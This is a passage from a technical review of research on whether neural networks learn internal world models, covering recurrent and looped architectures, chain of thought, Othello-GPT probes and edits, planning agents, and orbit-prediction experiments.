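One remedy is to apply a nonlinear function to the memory after every update, for example by keeping only the sign of each number. This makes the model a true recurrent network. Merrill and colleagues show that a single layer can then imitate any finite automaton, but the model can no longer easily process tokens in parallel.

They also show that a linear layer can do the same if each token selects a full matrix instead of a diagonal one. The matrix for "swap positions 1 and 3" exchanges the first and third entries of the memory, and multiplying such matrices in order tracks the cups exactly. A computer can still multiply the matrices in pairs and then combine the results, as in the transformer's shortcut, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the length. But long products of matrices may shrink towards zero or grow very large during training.

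Full matrices also take a lot of computation, but changes that need less can provide some of the same tracking ability. The *eigenvalues* of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the memory along particular directions. In a diagonal matrix, they are the numbers on the diagonal. Mamba's are always positive, so they can never change the sign of a number in memory. If −1 is allowed, each flip of the light switch can change a stored +1 to −1 or back again. Complex eigenvalues can rotate a point around a circle, so a model can count events in threes by rotating the point a third of a turn for each one. But diagonal matrices still can't follow five cups, because the proof of that limit doesn't depend on the entries being positive.

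Negative eigenvalues do more when combined with some mixing. Swapping two entries leaves their sum alone and reverses the sign of their difference. Consider the update

*A* = *I* − β*vv*ᵀ

where *I* leaves the memory unchanged and *v* is a direction of length one along the difference between the two entries. With β = 0 nothing happens, with β = 1 both entries become their average, and with β = 2 they change places. The eigenvalue along *v* is 1 − β, so a model that allows only positive eigenvalues can blur two cups together but cannot swap them. One such update per token is enough if every shuffle is a single swap. An arbitrary rearrangement of five cups may take four swaps, so a layer that handles it in one token must multiply up to four updates together. DeltaNet, a family of linear recurrent networks, uses updates of this form, and a variant called DeltaProduct applies several of them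 per token.

### Writing the steps down

A transformer can gain serial steps by writing a chain of thought, with no change to its architecture. In the cup problem, it could write the new row after every shuffle: CBADE, then CBEDA, then CDEBA. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the result of one pass through the layers is available to the next. A pass only has to find the latest row and apply one shuffle to it, which takes a fixed number of layers.

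Chain of thought greatly expands what a transformer can compute. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a 2023 proof by Feng and colleagues that a chain of thought of polynomial length lets transformers go beyond the problems shallow circuits can solve to all of P, the problems a computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps. The model must write at least one token for every step. It also keeps its record of the world's state partly in the text instead of the activations, so if it records the state incorrectly, later steps start from the mistake.

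### Running the same layers again

*Looped transformers*, also called recurrent-depth models, add serial steps without writing intermediate tokens, by passing the activations through the same block of layers several times before producing each token. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that this separates the depth of the computation from the number of weights, an idea that goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2019. Huginn-0125, a recent example, has two layers at the start, four in the middle and two at the end. *LoopCD* (2026) describes a set-up that runs the middle four 32 times, so the activations pass through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores the weights of only eight.

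A fixed number of loops is still a fixed depth, so looping 32 times does not remove the theoretical limit. Letting the number of loops grow with the input's length does. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that a number of loops logarithmic in that length is enough to simulate any finite automaton, and therefore to track five cups, without a chain of thought. The same weights work for every length, but the survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that numerical precision must grow with the number of loops.

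Looped transformers are also limited in what they can compute. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that circuits can reproduce a looped transformer with a depth that grows only in proportion to the number of loops. A model with logarithmically many loops should therefore be unable to solve some problems in P that a long chain of thought can solve, unless another widely believed conjecture about parallel computation is false.

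*Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) considers looped models limited by memory rather than depth. They carry only a small, fixed-size state from one loop to the next, while a chain of thought leaves a growing transcript. This limit hardly matters for the order of five cups, which fits in 7 bits, but the order of a thousand cups takes about 8,500 bits.

It is much less clear whether trained looped models use their extra steps as the proofs suggest. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* cites an analysis of Huginn that found only marginal gains from additional loops and little sign of interpretable hidden reasoning. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) calls the evidence for a literal hidden chain of thought "mixed and depth-dependent". To help clarify this, the survey proposes training a looped model on short strings to recognise a regular language, the kind of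 pattern a finite automaton can check, and then testing it on longer strings.

### What trained transformers learn

Liu and colleagues' theorems show that weights implementing shortcuts exist, but not that training will find them. In their experiments, shallow transformers trained in the ordinary way to imitate a wide variety of automata did learn shortcuts. These generalised poorly to sequences of unfamiliar length, and with limited supervision the transformers did worse than recurrent networks. Transformers trained to write out intermediate steps and favour recent tokens learned the step-by-step method instead.

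Networks can also need more depth in practice than theory requires. Merrill and colleagues compared two problems with 60 states each. One uses the rearrangements of five cups that an even number of swaps can produce, and the other is a solvable system in which order still matters. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences on both. The TC⁰ limit can't explain this on the solvable problem, because the construction by Liu and colleagues shows that a transformer of fixed depth can solve it. That transformer might have to be much larger than anybody would train, so the networks may have needed more layers because they were too small or because the solution is hard to learn.

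In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined how language models follow permutations, including those of five objects, when trained or fine-tuned to do so, and found two methods. Some models combined stretches of shuffles in parallel over successive layers, much as in the doubling shortcut. Others first worked out in their early layers whether the number of swaps was odd or even. Any given row of cups can result from an odd number of swaps or an even number, but never both, so this step rules out 60 of the 120 possible rows. These models then used the combining method to find the correct row among those remaining.

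Models that relied on combining alone tended to learn faster and generalise better. Architecture and pre-training both affected which method a model learned, so two networks able to express the same solution may still learn different ones. Neither method goes through the rows one at a time. Li, Guo and Andreas left open whether language models use these mechanisms to follow situations described in ordinary language.

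## Inside small networks trained on games and programs

Tracking an Othello board is harder than tracking a row of shuffled cups, because one move can flip discs along several lines at once and the list of moves doesn't record which discs flipped. Researchers have also studied Othello more closely than any other small world, and later groups have tested the first results with better tools.

### Reading and changing the board

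Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT separately on about 140,000 games, mostly between strong human players, and on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network's most probable next move was illegal 5.17% of the time after training on the human games and 0.01% of the time after training on the random games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games cannot explain this, because when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, the retrained network still made illegal choices only 0.02% of the time on sequences absent from its training data.

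The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer, which can combine activations in nonlinear ways, misclassified only 1.7% at the seventh layer, compared with 26% on an untrained network. But a probe that powerful may compute some of the board state itself, so the case that the network represents the board rested on the interventions.

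One of these changed square E6 from white to black. In a simplified version, it is Black's turn and two lines run through E6:

```
D6 empty    E6 white    F6 black
E4 empty    E5 white    E6 white    E7 empty
```

Black can play D6, which traps E6 against F6. Black can't play E4, because the line from E4 through E5 and E6 has no black disc at its far end. If E6 were black, D6 would trap nothing and become illegal, while E4 would trap E5 and become legal.

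To make the change, Li and colleagues ran the network on the list of moves and paused it partway through its layers. They calculated how to adjust the activations at the latest move so that the probe's output for E6 shifted from white to black while its outputs for the other squares stayed the same. They applied the adjustment in repeated small steps, then let the next layer run. That layer also uses the activations at earlier moves, which still reflect a white disc, so it may undo part of the change. They therefore made the same edit after each remaining layer. In an example with square C4, the next layer restored the disc's old colour after the first edit, but the new colour held after further edits.

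To score an edit, they counted the legal moves on the altered board, took the same number of the network's most probable moves, and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. In the example above, a network that ignored the edit would make two errors, one for D6 and one for E4. The network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 edits, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. On another 1,000 edits, which produced boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The result on impossible boards is their most persuasive, because no game in the training data could have supplied the right moves for those boards.

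Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn to see which ones a predicted move depended on. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. Many other squares also affected the predictions of the network trained on human games, as expected if it had learned to imitate players who consider the whole position.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because they used the wrong labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes on the network trained on random games then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% using black and white labels.

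These labels suit the network because it predicts moves for both sides, and the rule for a legal move is the same for each. Suppose an activation is positive when a disc belongs to the player about to move and negative when it belongs to the opponent. A positive value then means a black disc on Black's turns and a white disc on White's turns. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and cannot reverse the meaning of one of them depending on whose turn it is, so a probe for colour fails even though the activations contain that information. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that select which earlier moves to draw on, and Nanda and colleagues also found some that attended only to every second move and so collected one player's moves.

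The new labels made the edits simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers, the probe's "mine" direction for that square, to the activations at every layer. The predictions then contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they erased a disc instead, the average was 0.02, compared with 2.73 without the edit. Mitchell, who had found the nonlinear probes unconvincing, reports in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that she and some collaborators tried to disprove the linear result and failed.

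A high probe score may still owe a lot to the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, estimated how accurate a predictor could be if it used who placed each disc, and how long ago, but never worked out a flip. Garg then trained new probes on the original network:

| Labels | Probe | Probe accuracy | Accuracy without flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | linear | 74% | 80% |
| Black, white, empty | nonlinear | 89% | 80% |
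| Mine, theirs, empty | linear | 99% | 81% |

The linear probe for colour does worse than the predictor that ignores flips, so its score is not evidence that the network computes flips. The "mine" and "theirs" probe closes 92% of the gap between that predictor and a perfect score. Garg used fewer training examples than the earlier studies, which probably explains why the nonlinear probe scored lower than in Li and colleagues' study.

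A network may not use the board even when a probe can read it accurately. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks of different depths. Even a network with one layer and one attention head chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read most of the board from it. But when they edited the network's representation of the board, its moves didn't change to match, so it wasn't using that representation to choose them. A network with four layers did use its representation of the board.

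In the eight-layer version, editing the board representation in a single layer worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect, although probes there were about 99.5% accurate. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network completes the board in the middle layers and uses it there to choose a move. If so, the copy in the last layers is no longer used, and a researcher who edited only that copy would wrongly conclude that the network never used a board.

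### Rules that build a board and rules that read it

The student researchers who found the narrow rules about A4, B4 and C4 conjectured in 2024 that Othello-GPT works out the board by combining many such rules instead of running one compact algorithm. Mitchell compares this collection of rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, the cumbersome scheme of circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict, mostly accurately, where the planets would appear.

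The compact algorithm would update the board one move at a time, as a recurrent network could. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about as many layers as the game has moves to do this, because each layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier moves but not the finished boards computed in higher layers. The doubling shortcut for shuffled cups doesn't help much either, because the effect of a series of Othello moves depends on the starting board, and there are far too many possible boards to store the effect on each. An eight-layer network therefore has to assemble the board from partial results, and one way to do that is with a large set of rules that correct one another.

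Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for rules by fitting a decision tree to each unit in the network. Each tree used up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move to predict how active its unit would be. For 913 of the 2,048 units in one of the later layers, the tree accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the unit's activity. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such units throughout it with their trees, but its accuracy fell sharply when they removed the units instead.

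They also switched off only the units that detected one particular pattern, such as a diagonal line of discs that makes H3 legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where the move depended on that pattern, compared with 8% of positions where a different line made it legal. The rules therefore contribute to the predictions, but in most cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms also contribute.

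These rules do a different job from the student researchers' rule about A4, which helps to establish who owns a disc. The decision trees start from a board where each disc's owner is already known, and many of the units they describe detect that a move is legal. Any Othello program has to check a rule such as "if D6 is empty, E6 is theirs and F6 is mine, then D6 is legal". An ordinary program would run the same check at each square in turn, while a transformer handles all the squares in a single pass and may need a separate copy of the check for each. Finding many local rules at this stage is not evidence against an internal board, because the rules take the state of the board as input.

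The edits show that later layers use the board state that the rules compute. In this case, the bag of heuristics is the mechanism that produces the state representation, so finding such rules is not evidence against the representation.

Some rules do seem to bypass the network's internal board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the network first had the whole board right with the layer where it first had the right set of legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, the legal moves sometimes came first, and this became more common as the game went on. Most empty squares are legal late in the game, so a simpler test, perhaps of which discs surround a square, may be enough. But edits to the internal board after the thirtieth move still reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network probably uses both the board and simpler rules at once.

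The combination is also less accurate than the near-perfect scores suggest. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, not just how often its first choice is illegal. This total rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58, which is consistent with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the model's representation of the board becomes less accurate towards the end.

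### The seven-model replication

Most of these results concern one small transformer or close copies of it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on the same two sets of Othello games. When trained on all the random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1% for the next move. Pretraining on ordinary language often made the models worse at Othello, especially when they had few games to learn from.

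The models made more errors when they had to produce two moves in a row. Error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2% after training on all the random games, and between 22% and 37% after training on all the human games. A legal second move requires no strategy, only a correct update of the board after the first, so the extra errors may mean that the models track the board less reliably than their one-move scores suggest. Yuan and Søgaard instead treat the task as a test of longer-term planning.

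Yuan and Søgaard compared what the models had learned by fitting a map from one model's final activations to another's and measuring how similar the results were. The scores ranged from 69% to 97%, which Yuan and Søgaard consider stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. It seems weaker in at least one respect, because it compares models with each other rather than with the board. Two models could be similar because both encode the latest move and the stage of the game. The compared models had also trained on only 20,000 games each. After training on that many random games, they chose illegal moves between 24% and 38% of the time, so whatever they shared was not an accurate representation of the board. Yuan and Søgaard made no interventions, and all seven models are transformers. Their study therefore shows that many transformers can learn to play legally, but it adds little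 to the evidence that they do so by using a representation of the board.

### From states to transitions

Othello-GPT also represents part of how a move changes the board. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could identify which discs the latest move had flipped. When they removed this signal for one disc, the network's predictions mostly matched the board as it would have been without that flip. Measured against that board, the predictions averaged 0.49 errors, down from 1.69 before the edit. This signal is one component of a transition model, though the network may not apply the flips to a stored copy of the previous board.

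Cao and colleagues looked for the rules of the game in the network's activations. A move can be illegal because the square is occupied, because it traps nothing, or because it would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from each of these three kinds of illegal move. An illegal move also tended to disturb the usual distance between the activations at successive moves. A detector based on this disturbance gave a random illegal move a higher score than a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are correlations, and Cao and colleagues left testing whether the network uses the information to later work.

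Computer programs offer another kind of known world, because each command has an exact effect. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard (2024) trained a transformer on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each example gave several pairs of grids, showing the robot's world before and after, followed by a program that turned one into the other. The text never showed the states in between. As the trained network wrote a program, probes could read from its activations where the robot would be and which way it would face after each command. The probes became more accurate during training as the network got better at writing correct programs.

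Here too, the activations might hold only the text of the program, leaving the probe to work out what the commands do. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing the meanings of the commands, for example by exchanging left and right turns, and training new probes to read the states that would result. If the probes were doing all the interpretation, they should have learned the altered meanings about as easily as the real ones. The new probes did worse, so the activations must have contained something specific to the real meanings. To represent the state after each command, the network has to compute the command's effect somehow. But Jin and Rinard didn't change the activations, so they didn't show that the network relies on these states when it writes programs.

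*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, examines whether a network that is given the whole board also works out what will happen next. It studies Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program whose network is a transformer with one token per square. In some positions, the network represented the best moves for later turns, and its choice of the current move depended heavily on them. The activations on a square could affect this choice because a piece would land there two turns later. In positions with one clear best line, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

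Leela's network normally works alongside a search program that tries out moves explicitly, and it learned by imitating the results of that search. It may have learned to do a little of the searching itself, or to recognise positions in which a familiar sequence of moves works. Either way, it represents consequences of moves that have not yet been played. The evidence covers only short sequences of good moves in selected positions, so it does not show that the network has a model that could predict the result of any move.

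The evidence for planning is more direct in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push may make the puzzle impossible. Thomas Bush and colleagues reported in 2025 on an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without any component designed to predict the next state. Its recurrent network runs several rounds of computation before each move. For each square, linear probes could read whether the agent would later push a box from there and in which direction. Together these readings formed a plan, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets and changed when a route turned out to be blocked.

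Bush and colleagues then added directions from the probes to the activations, and the agent formed and carried out different plans. The agent also solved more puzzles when given extra rounds of computation before its first move. These results fit a process that evaluates possible routes, since a fixed table of responses would not improve with more computation. The architecture probably helped, because the network repeats the same computation in every round and its memory has the same grid layout as the warehouse. Bush and colleagues found plans, which depend on what a push will do, but they did not isolate a transition model that could predict the result of any push.

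### What a known world can show

In a small world, a researcher can calculate the correct result of any edit, even for a board that no game can reach. This is rarely possible with ordinary text. The researcher also knows what to look for, but the first linear probes for Othello still used unsuitable labels. In a large language model, a probe may fail simply because nobody has thought of the right description. Othello-GPT also has 25 million weights for a single game, which leaves plenty of room for separate rules about separate squares. A language model has to fit far more subjects into its weights, so training may favour general rules more strongly.

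A known world can also be a misleading example, because some worlds require a stored state much more than others. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained the same eight-layer transformer on Othello and on three simpler games. In two of them a player may place a disc next to any disc of the same colour, and in two of them discs never flip. Brodjian and colleagues scored the probes from 0, for a guess that ignores the network, to 1. They scored the edits from −1, if the prediction still matched the original board, to +1, if it matched the edited one:

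| Where a disc may go | Flips | Linear probe | Best edit using probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must trap discs | yes | 0.975 | +0.83 |
| Next to own colour | yes | 0.947 | +0.35 |
| Next to own colour | no | 0.988 | −0.23 |
| Must trap discs | no | 1.000 | −0.95 |

Probes could read the board in every game, but the edits worked well only in standard Othello. The scores of +0.35 and −0.23 varied a lot between training runs, though neither kind of edit succeeded in those games. In the last game, each square always receives the same colour, so the network never needs to represent colour separately. In the game where players place discs next to their own colour and nothing flips, the legal moves depend on colour, but each disc keeps its colour for the whole game, so the network can work it out directly from the list of moves. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that complicated rules leave fewer shortcuts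 that predict equally well. The edits may therefore work in standard Othello partly because its discs change colour often.

Large models must also handle many worlds at once. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on pairs of games with different rules for flipping or removing discs. The networks shared a representation of the board across both games. A direction from a probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe. In another pair, the rules were the same but the tokens for the squares were scrambled. Once the researchers rotated one set of activations to match the other, the network's representations of the two boards were nearly the same. But all the games used the same 8 × 8 grid, and most of the situations in a language model's training text have much less in common.

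Brodjian and colleagues also built a world closer to video, in which two discs drift across a flat scene and the network receives only one row of pixels per frame. Probes could read the discs' positions, but edits based on the probes did not move the discs in the predicted frame. The network appeared to shift the recent frames along and refine the result, without using a map of where the discs were.

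The researchers then changed the viewpoint from frame to frame and made the network finish computing its internal state before it received the next viewpoint. In a version with eight pixels per frame, the score for the better kind of edit rose from +0.21 to +0.55. The gain disappeared when the network could access all the earlier frames after receiving the viewpoint. A usable state formed when the network had to compute a state that would work for several possible viewpoints of the same scene and could not return to the earlier frames.

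## Experiments that change the architecture and keep the data

To find out what shapes a network's internal model, researchers also train different networks on the same data and compare the results. Some experiments change the architecture, while others change the form of the input, such as images instead of coordinates, or what the network learns to predict. An experiment that changes several of these at once can't show which change caused a difference in the results.

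### The inductive bias probe

Two networks that predict equally well may have learned different rules, and the difference may appear only when they learn something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) introduced a test for this, the *inductive bias probe*. An inductive bias is the kind of rule a learner tends to adopt when the data allow several. The probe gives a trained network small invented tasks and checks whether the network adopts rules that depend only on the true state of the world.

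Their simplest world is a lattice, a row of up to five positions. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) compares it to a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves. The frog starts on the first pad, and a network learns to predict its calls. For the test, the researchers give each pad a random label, 0 or 1, and label sequences of calls by the pad where they end:

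| Calls | Final pad | Label |
|---|---|---|
| right, right, left | 2 | 1 |
| stay, right, stay | 2 | 1 |
| right, right, stay | 3 | 0 |

Vafa and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the network, continuing its training on this new task with 100 labelled sequences, and record its answers on other sequences. They repeat this with new labels, for 100 copies in all. If the network's bias is towards the true state, each copy should give the same answer to any two sequences that end on the same pad, and often give different answers to sequences that end on different pads. They score each property separately, with 1 for perfect performance and 0 for an uninformative network. Both scores are necessary, because a network that gave every sequence the same answer would treat matching states alike without distinguishing any.

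### Planetary orbits

In the best-known use of the test, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them. That would repeat the step from Johannes Kepler's knowledge to Isaac Newton's. In the seventeenth century, Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs falling objects and tides.

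The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the resulting 20 billion tokens. Each token gave one coordinate of a position, rounded to one of 7,000 bins. The network predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all the variation. A high R² is fairly easy to reach here, since repeating a planet's last position would score about 0.998. But the network's average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that method's.

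The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. Given the force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit its predictions. They ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when they ran it on the output of a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

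A formula search returns a formula even when the predictions follow no law, so the five formulas are better evidence that the network had no consistent law of force than that it had learned five laws. A law of force would also have been little help in predicting the training data, because the simulation left out the planets' pull on each other. Every orbit was therefore an exact ellipse, and a network could predict it by continuing the curve. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but it too produced a wrong law.

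Three commercial language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were tested on a smaller version of the task. Each prompt contained one orbit and ten of its 450 force values, which were not identified as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, but the test covered only five solar systems.

### Five architectures on the same data

Vafa and colleagues also trained five architectures on the lattice and on Othello. They compared a simple recurrent network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers), a transformer, and two versions of Mamba, a state-space model. On the five-position lattice, every network's top prediction was always a legal move, and on Othello it was legal more than 99% of the time. Their scores on the inductive bias probe were much lower:

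| Architecture | Lattice: same state alike | Lattice: different states apart | Othello: same state alike | Othello: different states apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The transformer did worst on both lattice measures. A likely reason is that the other architectures carry a memory from one token to the next, so they naturally learn to update a position. Theoretical limits on transformers don't explain the result, because two layers are enough for a transformer to track a walker between two walls, and this one had twelve. However, the networks also differed in depth, since the two recurrent networks had only two layers on the lattice and the Mamba models had 24.

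The architectures ranked differently on Othello. The transformer was the most consistent when different sequences of moves led to the same board, but it was the second worst at telling different boards apart, ahead of only the LSTM. The test used only positions from the first ten moves, so it doesn't cover later play, when discs have changed colour many times.

The ranking of architectures also depends on which world the networks are trained on and what is measured. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compares networks trained on a hidden Markov model, where the correct belief about the hidden state is known exactly. Activations in Mamba and transformers formed similar patterns, grouped near the corners of the space of possible beliefs. A linear probe on Mamba's final layer partly predicted how uncertain the correct belief was (R² = 0.40). For an LSTM, which had the best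 scores on the lattice, the R² was 0.004.

Vafa and colleagues propose that the networks may group inputs by their legal next moves, which is simpler than grouping them by their true state. On the lattice, all three calls are legal from pads 2, 3 and 4, so a network that tracked only the legal next calls could treat these pads as one state. On both tasks, the fine-tuned copies of all five architectures were worse at distinguishing two states when those states had the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba model to predict the Othello board, the boards it got wrong often had the same legal moves as the true boards.

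The pads' closeness could also explain this pattern. Pads 2, 3 and 4 are on average 1.3 steps apart, compared with 2.3 steps for pairs of pads with different legal moves. A network that represented the frog's exact position but tended to give nearby pads the same answer would show the same pattern. Similarly, a network that represented every disc might give the same answer for two boards that differ by one disc, and this would lower its score on the probe.

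The networks also did much better when the new task was natural. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to say which colour had more discs, whether black had more discs in the top or the bottom half, and whether black had more along the edges. The transformer trained on Othello reached 96%, 97% and nearly 100% accuracy on these tasks, compared with 75%, 86% and 97% for one with no Othello training. Training on Othello had therefore taught it something useful about the board, despite its low scores on the probe.

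Vafa and colleagues report that the probe predicts success at new tasks. They combine its two scores into a ratio and give correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 on the three tasks, but without a plus or minus sign. Correlations calculated from their published scores are nearly the same size but negative, so networks with higher ratios tended to do worse. Much of this pattern comes from an untrained recurrent network with an extreme ratio of about 23, but among the five trained networks, the simple recurrent one also had the highest ratio and the lowest accuracy on all three tasks. The probe measures an aspect of how networks extrapolate, but these results do not show that a high score makes a network better at new tasks.

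### Smoother coordinates and a shorter memory

The orbit result might depend on how the network received its data. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, one for each bin. An untrained network has no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, so it has to learn the order of the bins from the data. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined the original network and found that it had learned this order only partly. A linear probe could read a token's true coordinate with an R² of about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate positions, a network can hardly calculate the distance in Newton's law.

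Using fewer bins helped. In experiments on simple waves, the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map when the number of bins doubled. Liu and colleagues then gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so it had no map to learn. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better, probably because small errors build up when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions, and rounding to bins corrects some of them. Liu and colleagues trained the network to handle such errors by adding random noise to the past positions. With the best amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins at every amount of data they tried.

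These changes to the input and the training did not lead the network to learn Newton's law. With a context window of 100 positions, it represented the geometry of the ellipse instead. Linear probes could read the ellipse's long and short axes and its orientation with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues cut the context window to two positions, the probes could read the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9.

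They chose two positions because Newton's law needs no more. The difference between the last two positions gives the planet's velocity, and over a short time step Δ*t*

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of the star's pull. A network with a longer window can fit a curve through many points, which averages out noise. The long window also gave more accurate predictions many steps ahead, so an engineer choosing a network by accuracy would have picked the one that used ellipses.

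### Whether a linear probe answers a fine-tuning test

Liu and colleagues show that the input format and the context window affect what a network represents. They do not show that their network would pass the original test, because they did not fine-tune it on forces and look for the law behind its predictions. A linear probe can find the force among many other things in the activations, but it does not test whether the network relies on the force when learning a new task, as fine-tuning on a few examples does. They also made no interventions, so the network could represent the force without using it.

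With a window of two, however, the force representation is unlikely to be inert. To predict accurately, the network must compute something close to the last term of the equation, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The finding is also less surprising because the short window nearly guarantees it. It is good evidence that a restriction can make a network compute a particular quantity, but weaker evidence that the network discovered a law.

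The new orbits were also simpler because every star had the same mass and every orbit used the same time step, while the original stars varied in mass. You can calculate a planet's velocity from two positions, but not how strongly its star pulls, so a network would need at least a third position to predict the original orbits.

A probe for the current state can also miss errors in a transition model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, showed this with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They gave a planner the true state and added noise to its predictions of what would happen next. Probes still read the state perfectly, but the planner performed worse.

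Fine-tuning tests can also miss a world model that a network uses. Editing Othello-GPT's internal board changes its moves, so the network uses that board for the game it was trained on, however it may behave when fine-tuned on random labels. A network can use a world model for one task without generalising from it on another, so editing and fine-tuning can give different results without either being wrong.

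The same study by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider includes a cleaner test of input format. They trained three kinds of agent with a built-in world model on simple physical tasks, giving some agents the true positions and velocities and others only images. The agents given images predicted their own future internal states less accurately, partly because they had trouble working out velocities, but some still did well at the task. The researchers then removed the parts of one such agent that had learned to choose actions and judge outcomes, so it had to plan with its transition model alone. Its performance fell sharply on two of the three tasks. Agents given the true state did as well as before after the same change.

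### Predicting several tokens ahead

Changing the training target can affect a transformer's internal model even if the architecture stays the same. Ordinary training rewards only predicting the next token, so it does little to make a network represent two situations alike if they differ now but lead to the same outcome. *Multi-token prediction* also trains the network to predict tokens further ahead.

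Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, found a drawback to training a model to predict several tokens ahead. Suppose a model sees the routes A to C to E and B to D to E. If it also learns to predict two steps ahead, the shared destination E makes it treat C and D as similar, so learning that A leads to C also strengthens a step from A to D, which appears nowhere in the data and may be impossible. On a random network of 100 places, the probability the model gave to legal moves fell from 0.995 with ordinary training to 0.985 with prediction four tokens ahead.

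Their remedy is to train each long-range prediction to match the activations that the network produces when it actually goes through the steps in between. They tried both methods on taxi routes through Manhattan:

| Training target | Same continuations from the same place | Different places told apart | Trips completed despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.11 | 0.36 | 69% |
| Next eight tokens | 0.11 | 0.29 | 72% |
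| Next eight tokens, with the remedy | 0.14 | 0.29 | 73% |
| True street map | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Both targets made the network slightly more robust, but it remained far from the true map and became worse at distinguishing places.

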